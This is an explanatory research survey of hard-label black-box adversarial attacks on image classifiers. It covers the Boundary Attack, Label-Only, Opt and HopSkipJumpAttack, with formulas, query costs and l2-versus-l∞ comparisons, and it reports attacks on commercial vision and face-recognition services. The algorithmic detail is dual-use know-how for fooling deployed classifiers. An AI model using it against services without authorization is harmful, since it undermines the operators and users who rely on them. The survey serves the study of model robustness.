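# Hard-label black-box attacks on image classifiers, and why l∞ budgets are harder for them than l2 budgets

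## Hard-label attacks, distance norms and how success is measured

A hard-label attack tries to make an image classifier mislabel an image when the attacker can submit images but see only the predicted class. The attacker alters an image slightly, submits it, reads the label and tries again, often thousands of times, until the classifier mislabels an image that looks almost like the original. Many papers call these attacks decision-based, a term from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge. They argued that the category deserved separate study.

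Researchers mostly measure the size of a change to an image with one of two norms. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the l∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. For several years, hard-label attacks did much better under l2 limits than under l∞ limits. The gap could come from l∞ itself, from how people built the attacks, or from how large a change they permitted under each norm.

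### Images, classifiers and the decision boundary

A colour image is a grid of pixels with three values each, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store each value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and most papers divide the values by 255 to scale them to between 0 and 1. The values form a vector x of d numbers when laid end to end. CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32×32 pixels, so d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. Researchers commonly rescale images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, to 224×224 pixels, which gives d = 150,528.

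Given an image x, a classifier computes a score for every class and predicts the class with the highest score, written f(x). The attacker adds a change δ, called the perturbation, to the image. An adversarial example is an image x + δ that is close to x but receives a different label. In an example from Brendel and colleagues, a network recognises a tiger cat but predicts a bus after a small, specific change to the pixels. Every pixel value must stay between 0 and 1 for the altered image to be valid. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong class, while a targeted attack aims for one class chosen in advance.

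The decision boundary is the set of points where the predicted class changes. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) describes it with a margin S. In the untargeted case, S(x′) is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the original class. S is negative where the classifier predicts the original label, positive where it predicts another, and zero on the boundary.

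### What the attacker can observe

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel value. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, but these include the class scores, so the attacker can calculate S(x′). In a hard-label attack, the attacker learns only the sign of S(x′). *GuidedRay* (2026) states the rules in a typical current form, with one top label per query and no access to architecture, parameters, gradients, scores or training data. Some attackers also use a surrogate model, a network of their own from which they guess the target's gradients.

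Papers use these terms differently. Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, use "black-box" only for attacks that have access to scores and treat hard-label attacks as a third kind. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, define a "label-only" setting in which the attacker may get a ranked list of the top k labels. This is the hard-label setting only when k = 1.

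A service that returns only a label often does so because its users want nothing else. Ilyas and colleagues point to Google Photos, which tagged uploaded pictures without attaching scores. Google's Cloud Vision service did return scores, but only for some of the top classes, and they did not add up to one. An operator worried about attacks has another reason to withhold scores, since score-based attacks use them to estimate the gradient.

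Queries also cost money and time and may expose an attack, so researchers count them carefully. Ilyas and colleagues reported that the company Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per thousand predictions after the first 2,500, so a million queries would cost about $2,400. Chen and colleagues cite a limit of 1,800 requests a minute on Google's vision service, so a million queries would take over nine hours. They add that an operator might treat a burst of near-identical images as fraud and block it.

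### The formal problem

The hard-label problem is to

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and x + δ ∈ [0,1]^d,

where the attacker can learn about f only by submitting points and reading labels. For a targeted attack the condition becomes f(x + δ) = t, with t the chosen class. Experiments usually add a budget ε, the largest norm that still counts as a success, and a limit on the number of queries. If the attack has found nothing within both limits when the queries run out, it has failed.

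An attack can look for the smallest adversarial perturbation or for any adversarial perturbation within the budget. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a large comparison of black-box attacks, gives the first problem as the general form of hard-label attacks and the second as the general form of score-based attacks. The two kinds of attack also start on opposite sides of the decision boundary. A score-based attack starts from a correctly classified image and moves outward, while a hard-label attack starts from an image that already gets a label the attacker wants, such as noise or a photograph of the target class, and moves back towards the original.

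The search has to start at the boundary because the label carries no signal anywhere else. Suppose a model gives "cat" a score of 0.90, and a small change to the image lowers that to 0.89. An attacker who sees scores learns that the change helped, but one who sees only labels gets "cat" both times. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) explain in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* that the usual attack objective becomes a step function when only labels are available. It is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the boundary, so estimating its slope by comparing two nearby points gives zero unless the boundary runs between them. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) likewise attributes the difficulty to having to keep the search in a narrow region around the boundary.

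Cheng and colleagues found a way to get a smoother quantity out of labels. Pick a direction d and ask how far one must travel from the original image before the label changes:

g(d) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x + λ d/‖d‖) ≠ f(x).

The papers use d for both the number of pixel values and a direction, but inside g it is always a direction. Binary search measures this boundary distance. If the label is right at distance 0 and wrong at distance 1, the attacker tests 0.5, keeps the half that contains the change, and repeats; ten queries narrow the interval to about a thousandth. A ray can cross the boundary more than once, and binary search alone may then find a crossing that is not the nearest. Cheng and colleagues therefore first move outward in small steps when they have no earlier estimate. A small turn of the direction usually changes g only a little, so an optimiser can follow its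 slope, but measuring a single value of g takes many queries.

### l2, l∞ and the usual budgets

For a perturbation with entries δ₁, …, δ_d, the two norms are

‖δ‖2 = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²) and ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|,

and they always satisfy

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖2 ≤ √d ‖δ‖∞.

The left inequality becomes an equality when the attacker changes only one pixel value. The right one becomes an equality when every value moves up or down by the same amount, which makes the perturbation a multiple of a sign vector, a vector whose entries are all +1 or −1. The perturbations within an l∞ budget form a d-dimensional cube with 2^d corners, each in the direction of a sign vector, while those within an l2 budget form a ball. Since √d is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet, two perturbations with the same l∞ norm can differ in l2 norm by those factors.

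The usual budgets are conventions. For CIFAR-10, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended models, sets l∞ at 8/255 (about 0.031) and l2 at 0.5. It uses thresholds already established in the literature, on the principle that no permitted change should alter an image's true class. For ImageNet, its l∞ budget is 4/255 (about 0.016). Papers on black-box attacks use larger l∞ budgets for ImageNet. Ilyas and colleagues, Chen and Gu, and *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) all use 0.05, roughly three times as much, and *Square Attack* also uses an l2 budget of 5.

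The inequality makes these figures comparable. The third column below is the l2 length of a perturbation that changes every pixel value by the full l∞ budget.

| Dataset and l∞ budget | √d | l2 length at a corner of the cube | l2 budget in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.4 | 1.74 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet at 224×224, 0.05 | 388 | 19.4 | 5 |

In both rows the corners of the l∞ cube lie three to four times further out than the l2 budget reaches. The l2 ball extends beyond the cube in other places, so neither set contains the other. With an l2 budget of 0.5, for example, an attacker can change a single pixel value by 0.5 if the others stay fixed, which is sixteen times what the l∞ budget permits. The definitions don't determine which l2 budget is the fair counterpart of a given l∞ budget, so a claim that one norm is harder always depends on the particular pair of budgets compared.

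*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the standard l∞ budget for CIFAR-10, 8/255, is unrealistically strong, because even simple detection algorithms identify the altered images almost perfectly. The experiments supporting this claim cover only one set of attacks, AutoAttack, and the usual hard-label problem does not include a detector. But a smaller l∞ budget would make every l∞ attack appear less successful, so the choice of budget affects any comparison between norms.

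### Reference attacks and adversarial training

Hard-label results mean little without knowing what an attacker with more information could do, and a few older methods serve as yardsticks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, is a white-box attack that takes one step:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J),

where J is the loss the network was trained to reduce. Every pixel value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss, so the perturbation sits at a corner of the l∞ cube (unless a value runs into 0 or 1). Goodfellow and colleagues explain its power with a linear model. If the model has n inputs and its weights have average size m, this perturbation shifts the output by εmn. The shift grows with the number of inputs while the l∞ norm stays at ε.

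Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller size α and after each one moves the image back inside the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇ₓ L) ),

where L is again the loss and Π is the move back, which for l∞ is a clip of each value. They found that runs from many random starting points ended at similar loss values, and took this as evidence that other attacks relying on the gradient would do little better.

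The same paper built a defence around PGD called adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images so that it resists such attacks. Mądry and colleagues define the goal as choosing the weights θ that minimise the average, over the data, of the largest loss any permitted δ can cause. In practice, PGD searches for the δ that causes the largest loss, and ordinary training then uses the resulting images. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with seven PGD steps and ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack.

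Square Attack is the usual benchmark for score-based attacks. It changes the perturbation in a square patch at a random position and keeps the change if it reduces the original class's lead over the next-highest-scoring class. In the l∞ version, nearly every pixel value stays at +ε or −ε from the original, so the search runs over the corners of the l∞ cube. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with a limit of 10,000 queries. Against ResNet-50, a standard undefended network, the l∞ version with a budget of 0.05 never failed and needed 73 queries on average. The l2 version with a budget of 5 failed on 0.7% of images and averaged 616 queries.

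At these budgets, l∞ was the easier norm for attacks with access to scores. The comparison is imperfect because the two versions sample their perturbations differently, but it is evidence against the idea that l∞ is harder for every attacker. It also makes it seem more likely that the early trouble hard-label attacks had with l∞ was specific to those attacks.

### Measures, and a trap in the query counts

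The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that are misclassified within both the norm budget and the query limit. Most papers attack only images that the model originally classified correctly, and report the mean and median number of queries along with the success rate. Some report distance instead. Chen and colleagues give the median norm reached after a fixed number of queries, and Brendel and colleagues give the median squared l2 distance divided by the number of pixel values. These different measures cannot be compared without conversion.

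Papers on defended models usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly under attack. Robust accuracy equals the original accuracy times one minus the attack's success rate. If a model classifies 90% of clean images correctly and the attack succeeds on half of those, its robust accuracy is 45%.

Measuring the true robust accuracy would require checking every permitted perturbation, which Croce and colleagues note is intractable in general. Any real attack gives only an upper bound, and a weaker attack gives a higher one. For example, the same network, trained by Mądry and colleagues, had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

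Mean and median query counts normally cover successful attacks only, so an attack that quickly breaks just the easiest images can look faster than one that breaks nearly all of them. Chen and Gu report results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet with an l∞ budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. HopSkipJumpAttack, an earlier hard-label method, had a median of 183 queries, and their own attack, RayS, had a median of 296. But HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on only 19.9% of the images, while RayS succeeded on 99.8%. If failures were counted too, HopSkipJumpAttack's median would be above the 10,000-query limit, because it failed on about 80% of the images.

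Andriushchenko and colleagues found the same effect in their l2 test on the Inception v3 network, where it made their own method, Square Attack, look slower than it was. Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries, while SimBA-DCT, another score-based method, averaged 651. But Square Attack failed on only 7.1% of images, against 35.5% for SimBA-DCT, so its average included many hard images on which SimBA-DCT failed. When they counted only the images on which all the compared attacks succeeded, Square Attack's average fell to 352 and SimBA-DCT's barely changed, at 647. This comparison is fairer, but it covers only the easier images. A plot of success rate against number of queries avoids the problem because failures stay in the denominator at every point. Where a paper gives only a table, the query counts can be compared meaningfully only when the success rates are close.

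## 2017–2019: the first hard-label attacks

Between December 2017 and July 2018, three groups published hard-label attacks that worked on ImageNet networks. The first was the Boundary Attack by Brendel and colleagues, who reported that earlier hard-label attacks had worked only on simple models or simple datasets. The Boundary Attack takes a random walk along the decision boundary. The Label-Only attack by Ilyas and colleagues builds a substitute for the missing score, and the Opt attack by Cheng and colleagues searches for the direction in which the boundary is nearest. The Boundary and Opt attacks minimise l2 distance, while the Label-Only attack works within an l∞ budget.

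### Boundary Attack: a random walk

An untargeted Boundary Attack starts from random noise, redrawn until the model gives it a wrong label, and a targeted one starts from a photograph of the target class. Both then repeat four steps:

1. Draw a random number for each pixel value from a Gaussian distribution, and scale the resulting vector to a small fraction of the current distance from the original.
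2. Add the vector to the current image and project the result onto the sphere around the original, so that the distance stays the same. This is the sideways step.
3. Move a little towards the original.
4. Keep the new image if the model still gives it a wrong label (or the target label). Otherwise return to the previous image.

The third step is there because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to the line back to the original, so random noise alone rarely brings the image closer. Dong, Su and colleagues (2019) showed in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* that, for noise of a given size at a given distance, the chance of getting closer falls at least as fast as 1/d², where d is the number of pixel values.

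The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways step, about half of the sideways steps should end on the side with the wrong label. The attack therefore tests the sideways step alone before moving inward. If far fewer than half succeed, the boundary curves too much for steps of that size, and the attack shortens them. If about half or more succeed, it lengthens them. It also shortens the inward step when that step fails too often, and it has converged once the inward step's length approaches zero.

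Brendel and colleagues found that the Boundary Attack, which uses only predicted labels, matched white-box attacks with full access to the model on 250 ImageNet images. They measured the median squared l2 distance divided by the number of pixel values. On ResNet-50 this was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ for the Boundary Attack, compared with 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for two white-box methods, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. For a 224×224 image with values between 0 and 1, these correspond to l2 lengths of about 0.12, 0.11 and 0.18.

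Cheng and colleagues objected that the comparison had favored the Boundary Attack. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a parameter that weighs the size of the perturbation against misclassification, and they say Brendel's group used the same value for all images. When Cheng's group tuned it for each image, the white-box attack averaged an l2 distance of 0.10 on CIFAR-10, while the Boundary Attack averaged 0.15 after about 220,000 queries.

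The walk was also very slow. Averaged over 20 images on ResNet-50, it took 1.2 million queries to converge, while DeepFool needed about 7 forward passes and 37 gradient computations. Much of the Boundary Attack's querying went into refinements too small for a real attacker to use. A median of 10⁻⁷ means a typical change of about 0.0003 per pixel value, less than a tenth of one step in an 8-bit image, so saving the image as an ordinary file would erase most of it. A perturbation that people don't notice takes far fewer queries. In one targeted example, after around 10,000 queries the image looked like a cat, with no visible trace of the dalmatian the attack had started from, but the network still classified it as a dalmatian.

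The Boundary Attack's main advantage was that it needed no gradient. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the outputs of a first, had seemed to stop gradient attacks because it made the gradients vanish. FGSM failed completely against a distilled CIFAR-10 network, but the Boundary Attack still succeeded. Its median squared l2 distance was 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ on the undistilled network, which corresponds to a perturbation about one and a half times as long. The attack also fooled two commercial Clarifai models that recognise brands and celebrities, although most of those perturbations were far larger than those for ImageNet networks.

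### Label-Only: a replacement for the score

Ilyas and colleagues set an l∞ budget of 0.05 at the start and aimed for a chosen target class. They reasoned that an image well inside the target class's region should keep its label after a little noise is added, while an image near the edge should often lose it. The share of noisy copies that keep the label can therefore substitute for the model's score.

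They first define a discretised score,

R(x) = k − rank(target class, x),

where the rank is the target's place in the list of k labels that the model returns. In the hard-label case k is 1, so R only distinguishes images that get the target label from images that do not. Averaging over noise turns it into something graded:

S(x) = average of R(x + u), with every entry of u drawn uniformly from −μ to μ.

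The attack estimates S from 50 noisy copies with μ = 0.001. If 45 copies of one image get the target label but only 30 copies of another do, the attack treats the first as the better image. This works only close to the boundary, because further inside the target region all 50 copies get the target label and S is flat again.

The attack uses natural evolution strategies (NES) to estimate the gradient of S from its values at random nearby points. It evaluates S at 50 points around the current image, in pairs on opposite sides, and averages the directions to these points, weighted by the values of S. Each value of S requires 50 labels, so one gradient estimate uses about 50 × 50 = 2,500 queries.

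The outer loop is a form of PGD inside a shrinking l∞ box. It starts from a photograph of the target class and clips every pixel value to within 0.5 of the original's. The attack then takes a gradient step that should raise S, clips the image to the box again and checks whether the classifier still returns the target label. If it does, the attack lowers the 0.5 limit by 0.001. If it doesn't, the attack tries shorter steps, and if these fail it widens the box slightly and shrinks it more slowly from then on. Going from 0.5 to 0.05 in steps of 0.001 takes 450 reductions, so even a run without failures would use over 1.1 million queries.

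On the Inception v3 network, the attack succeeded on 90% of 100 ImageNet images, with a median of 2.7 million queries. Two other attacks in the same paper help to locate the cost, since they used the same network, l∞ budget and random choice of targets:

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
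| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The last two attacks share the same outer loop. Removing the scores multiplied the number of queries by 54, close to the 50 noisy copies the attack needs to replace one score. The l∞ limit was the same in every row, so it can't explain the increase. The first attack designed for l∞ was extremely slow mainly because of how it made up for the missing scores.

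### Opt: searching over directions

Cheng and colleagues replaced the label with the boundary distance g(d), the distance from the original image to the first label change in direction d. The attack searches for the direction that minimizes g and places the adversarial image where the label first changes in that direction.

A flat boundary shows why g varies smoothly although the label does not. Let h be the shortest distance from the original image to the boundary. A ray at an angle φ to that shortest path meets the boundary at

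g = h / cos φ.

At 60 degrees g is 2h, and at 61 degrees it is about 2.06h. The attacker can measure this small increase and turn the other way. With curved boundaries g can still jump, for instance when a ray just misses a region that juts out towards the original, and Cheng and colleagues claim only that g is "usually continuous". They also show a two-dimensional example in which g is continuous even though the classifier is made of decision trees, whose output changes in steps.

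In the Opt attack, g is an l2 distance because the formula divides d by its Euclidean length. Dividing by the largest absolute entry of d instead would make g an l∞ distance, so the idea does not depend on l2. The published experiments measured only l2 distance.

Once the attack has a value of g for one direction, it can measure g for a neighbouring direction more cheaply. It tests the new ray at the old distance and moves outward or inward in steps of 1% until the label changes, which traps the boundary in a short interval. Binary search then narrows the interval. To estimate the gradient, the attack turns the direction slightly by adding a random Gaussian vector u and computes

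[g(d + βu) − g(d)] / β · u,

with β = 0.005. One such estimate is very noisy in a space this large, so the attack averages 20 of them.

The number of queries a gradient estimate takes depends on how precisely the attack measures g. Suppose two queries find an interval around the boundary that is 1% of the distance wide, and ten halvings narrow it to about a hundred-thousandth of the distance. Each new value of g then takes 12 queries, so 20 values take 240, and the attack needs more values to choose how far to move. Label-Only uses 2,500 queries per gradient, about ten times as many, but 240 is still a lot for information about 20 random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions on CIFAR-10 or 150,528 on ImageNet.

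Cheng and colleagues also gave the first proof that a hard-label attack converges. If the gradient of g changes smoothly, the number of steps needed to reduce the gradient's size to a tolerance τ is at most proportional to d/τ², where d is again the number of pixel values. The bound is 49 times as large for ImageNet as for CIFAR-10. It guarantees only that the attack reaches a point where the slope is nearly zero, which may not be the nearest point on the boundary.

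In untargeted tests on 100 images per dataset, the Opt attack did better than the Boundary Attack. On CIFAR-10 it reached an average l2 distance of 0.145 after about 134,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack reached 0.150 after 220,000. On ImageNet, with about 125,000 queries each, the Opt attack averaged 4.7 and the Boundary Attack 6.0. The three- to fourfold reduction in queries given in the paper's summary comes from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and the reduction on CIFAR-10 was smaller. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack ended slightly closer to the original.

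### Better guesses for the random walk

Other researchers kept the random walk but changed how it draws its steps. The Boundary Attack treats all pixel values alike and uses a rejected step only to adjust its step sizes.

*Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Biased Boundary Attack, which favours steps that seem likely to work. It replaces independent noise with Perlin noise, a smooth pattern from computer graphics, because neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar colours. It also concentrates changes where the current image still differs most from the original, and tilts steps towards the gradient of a surrogate model. In targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with a limit of 15,000 queries, the success rate rose from 33% to 85%. Perlin noise alone raised it to 57%, and the surrogate alone to 38%.

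Dong and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm that creates one changed copy of the image at a time and keeps the better of the two. It records which pixel values changed in successful steps and varies those more often. It searches for noise at 45×45 pixels and enlarges it to the full 112×112. After 5,000 queries against face-recognition models, its average squared distance was about 30 times smaller than that of the Opt attack, the next best. In a test on Tencent's public face-comparison service, with ten pairs of photographs and a limit of 10,000 queries, its distance was about six times smaller than the Boundary Attack's.

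Shi, Han and Tian (2020), in *Polishing Decision-based Adversarial Noise with a Customized Sampling*, varied each pixel value in proportion to its current perturbation and steered new steps away from directions that had just failed. They derived the first rule by expanding the Euclidean length of the perturbation after a step, so it is specific to l2. On CIFAR-10, with 300 queries and a random start, the method reduced the median l2 distance from 8.4 to 5.4, while the Boundary Attack reached 6.7. This was the best result among the methods they tested, but still more than ten times the usual budget of 0.5.

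### The picture by 2019

The new papers also compared the three original attacks. Dong and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 100 ImageNet images and reported average squared distances per pixel value. The table converts their ResNet-50 results to l2 distances, assuming 224×224 images.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-Only | 150 | 94 | 81 | 53 |
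| Opt | 66 | 44 | 34 | 7.6 |
| Boundary | 79 | 56 | 26 | 2.2 |
| Evolutionary | 31 | 9.7 | 5.2 | 1.1 |

In tests by Dong's group, the Opt attack led the Boundary Attack early on but had fallen behind by 10,000 queries, which contradicts the ranking by Cheng's group. The two papers report broadly similar distances for Opt and disagree mostly about the Boundary Attack. Cheng's group measured an average distance of 6.0 for it after about 123,000 queries, nearly three times the 2.2 that Dong's group found after 100,000. The papers used different images and perhaps different implementations.

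Brunner and colleagues could not confirm Opt's advantage either. Within 15,000 queries, its targeted success rate was 7%, against 33% for the ordinary Boundary Attack. Each of Opt's gradient estimates takes 240 queries, so that limit allows only about 60 of them. They had also tuned the Boundary Attack to take longer sideways steps and shorter inward ones, and noted that it did better than earlier papers had reported. Which attack did better therefore seems to have depended as much on the tuning and the query limit as on the underlying ideas.

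Label-Only came last in both comparisons, but the table measures l2 distance, which Label-Only doesn't try to minimise. Brunner and colleagues tried to make the norms comparable by counting any perturbation with an l2 length under 25.89 as a success, which is the length at a corner of the l∞ cube for a budget of 0.05 on their 299×299 images. Every perturbation within the l∞ budget passes this test, but an l2 attack can also pass while changing some pixels by far more than 0.05. The lenient threshold did not decide the result, though, since none of their Label-Only runs succeeded before 276,000 queries.

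By 2019, researchers knew that labels alone were enough to fool large image classifiers, and they saw the number of queries as the main obstacle. Chen and colleagues considered the Boundary Attack impractical for that reason, and both of that year's best-known successors, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack, tried to extract more information from each label. Most of the evidence came from attacks measured in l2. The NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, a public competition between attacks and defences, ranked attacks by their median l2 distance after 1,000 queries per image. Shi and colleagues chose l2 because they thought it described a model's robustness more accurately than l∞. None of these early papers tested an l2 method under an l∞ limit, so the low l∞ success rates that later tests found for such methods were not yet known.

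## 2019–2020: estimating the boundary's gradient from labels

The Boundary Attack discards random steps that fail, but failed steps also carry information. If a step brings back the original label, a step in the opposite direction probably leads further into the region the attacker wants. Three attacks from 2019 and 2020 use this to estimate the gradient of the margin S at the boundary, by adding up many random directions with the failed ones reversed. HopSkipJumpAttack and GeoDA have separate l2 and l∞ versions, while the published results for Sign-OPT are mainly for l2.

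### HopSkipJumpAttack

An untargeted HopSkipJumpAttack blends the original image x with random noise, and raises the share of noise until the label changes. A targeted one starts from an image of the target class. Each round then has three steps:

1. A binary search between the current image and the original finds a point x_t just on the wrong-label side of the boundary.
2. The attack submits B images at a short distance ρ from x_t, in random directions, and estimates the gradient from their labels.
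3. It moves along the estimate, starting with a step of length ‖x_t − x‖/√t in round t, and halves the step until the new image has a label the attacker wants.

The next round's binary search brings the image back to the boundary. B is 100 in the first round and grows in proportion to √t, where t is the round number, so it reaches 500 in round 25.

Let φ(x′) be +1 if x′ has a label the attacker wants and −1 if it does not, and let u₁, …, u_B be random directions of length 1. The estimate is

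w = (1/B) · Σ φ(x_t + ρu_b) u_b.

This average points along the gradient because S is zero at the boundary, so a short distance away

S(x_t + ρu) ≈ ρ · (∇S · u).

The label gives the sign of S, which shows whether u points up or down the gradient. Multiplying u by φ reverses every direction that points down, so each term in the sum has a positive component along the gradient. The components at right angles to the gradient are positive as often as negative, so they cancel out on average.

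The cancellation is slow in high dimensions. A random direction has an average component of only about √(2/(πd)) along the gradient, which is 0.014 for CIFAR-10 and 0.002 for ImageNet. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, derived how the accuracy depends on the number of probes. For a flat boundary and reliable labels, their formula reduces to

expected cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + π(d − 1)/(2B)),

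where the cosine is that of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient. With 100 probes it is 0.14 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on ImageNet, so the estimate is 82 and 89 degrees off. Bringing the angle down to 60 degrees would take about 1,600 probes on CIFAR-10 and 79,000 on ImageNet.

A gradient estimate that is 89 degrees off still helps at first, because the attack starts far from the original image. Suppose the boundary is flat and its nearest point is at distance 1 from the original, while the current image is on the boundary at distance 50. The attack takes a step of length 50 along an estimate with a cosine of 0.02. The step is nearly at right angles to the line back to the original, so the distance grows to about 71. It also carries the image 50 × 0.02 = 1 past the boundary. Measured along the gradient, the image is now at distance 2 from the original and the boundary is at distance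 1, so the image can move halfway back to the original before its label changes. This leaves it at a distance of about 35. From a distance of 5, a step of length 5 along an equally poor estimate would end at about 6.4, further out than before. Later rounds therefore need shorter steps and better estimates, which the attack's schedule provides.

### How far away to probe

Real boundaries curve, and the curvature biases the estimate. Chen and colleagues proved that, at a boundary point, the cosine between the average estimate and the true gradient is at least

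1 − 9L²ρ²d² / (8‖∇S(x_t)‖²),

where L limits how quickly the gradient changes from place to place. The bound concerns only the bias, and the random error from using a finite number of probes comes on top.

Curvature can change a probe's label only if the probe's direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient. In high dimensions, nearly all random directions are almost perpendicular to it, so the same curvature can change the labels of a larger share of the probes. Since ρ and d appear in the bound only as a product, ρ must shrink in proportion to 1/d to keep the bound from getting worse as images get larger.

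The probes cannot be arbitrarily short, though. The binary search stops slightly off the boundary, and if the remaining gap is much longer than the probes, all the probes return the same label. Chen and colleagues therefore set ρ to the current distance divided by the dimension d. They also tie the precision of the binary search to d, stopping it when its interval has shrunk to a fraction d^(−3/2) of its starting length for l2, or d^(−2) for l∞. On ImageNet this takes about 26 queries for l2 and 35 for l∞, far fewer than the gradient estimate uses. In a CIFAR-10 test with probes from a hundredth to a hundred times the recommended size, the recommended size gave the highest average cosine.

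The attack corrects for part of the remaining imbalance by subtracting the average label from each φ. If 90 of 100 probes return a wrong label, the uncorrected sum consists mostly of 90 random directions with equal weight. Subtracting the average, here 0.8, gives each of those 90 a weight of 0.2 and each of the other ten a weight of −1.8. Chen and colleagues proved that this reduces the variance when the labels are sufficiently unbalanced, and in their tests it also raised the cosine.

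The attack depends on an exact boundary point, so it is fragile when labels are noisy. A single wrong label can send the binary search to the wrong place. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues randomly changed 5% of the labels on MNIST, the attack's median perturbation grew from 0.006 to 0.022. Making each query three times and taking the majority label reduced it to 0.007, with about three times as many queries.

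### Two updates for two norms

The gradient estimate is the same for both norms, but the attack uses it differently and returns the image to the boundary differently. In the table, ξ is the step length, y is the image after the step, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that the binary search chooses.

| | l2 version | l∞ version |
|---|---|---|
| Step | y = x_t + ξ · w/‖w‖2 | y = x_t + ξ · sign(w) |
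| Return | x + a(y − x) | clip each value of y to within c of the original, with c = a‖y − x‖∞ |

Written out for pixel value i, the clip is

max{ min{ yᵢ, xᵢ + c }, xᵢ − c }.

The formula in the paper has yᵢ and xᵢ swapped in two places. As printed, it would reset every value that fell below the original instead of clipping.

For example, suppose three pixel values differ from the original by 0.30, −0.10 and 0.02. Going halfway back in the l2 version halves all three, to 0.15, −0.05 and 0.01, which shortens the perturbation but keeps its direction. In the l∞ version, halving the largest change gives 0.15, −0.10 and 0.02. This alters the direction because only the largest changes are cut.

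The l∞ step has the same form as FGSM. Chen and colleagues chose it because it converged faster in practice. Their convergence theorem covers only l2. It assumes two classes, a smooth margin and access to the true gradient. Let r_t be the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the line from the original to x_t. For steps of length ‖x_t − x‖ · t^(−q), with q between ½ and 1,

1 − r_t ≤ C · t^(q−1)

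for some constant C. As r_t approaches 1, the line meets the boundary at a right angle, as it would at the nearest point, although other points can satisfy this too. The theorem does not cover an attack that has to estimate the gradient from labels. The step size in the actual attack also corresponds to q = ½, which is just outside the range of the theorem, but it did best among the schedules the group tried on CIFAR-10.

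### Distances in both norms

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a 20-layer ResNet and on 100 ImageNet images with ResNet-50. The table lists the median distance at each query count, alongside the usual budget.

| Dataset and norm | Goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2 | Untargeted | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
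| CIFAR-10, l2 | Targeted | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, l∞ | Untargeted | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10, l∞ | Targeted | 0.134 | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.031 |
| ImageNet, l2 | Untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 | 5 |
| ImageNet, l2 | Targeted | 72.0 | 38.8 | 10.95 | 5 |
| ImageNet, l∞ | Untargeted | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 | 0.05 |
| ImageNet, l∞ | Targeted | 0.329 | 0.219 | 0.091 | 0.05 |

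These figures give little support to the idea that l∞ is harder. As a fraction of its budget, the l∞ median is smaller than the l2 median in eleven of twelve comparisons, partly because the usual l∞ budgets are generous compared with the l2 budgets. The exception is the targeted attack on CIFAR-10 after 5,000 queries, where the two fractions are close. However, the l∞ distance fell more slowly on ImageNet. Between 1,000 and 20,000 queries, it fell by a factor of 8 for untargeted attacks and 3.6 for targeted ones, while the l2 distance fell by factors of 12 and 6.6. The untargeted l∞ result on ImageNet is also hard to reconcile with the 19.9% success rate that Chen and Gu later measured at a budget of 0.05, since a median of 0.017 means that more than half the images were well inside that budget.

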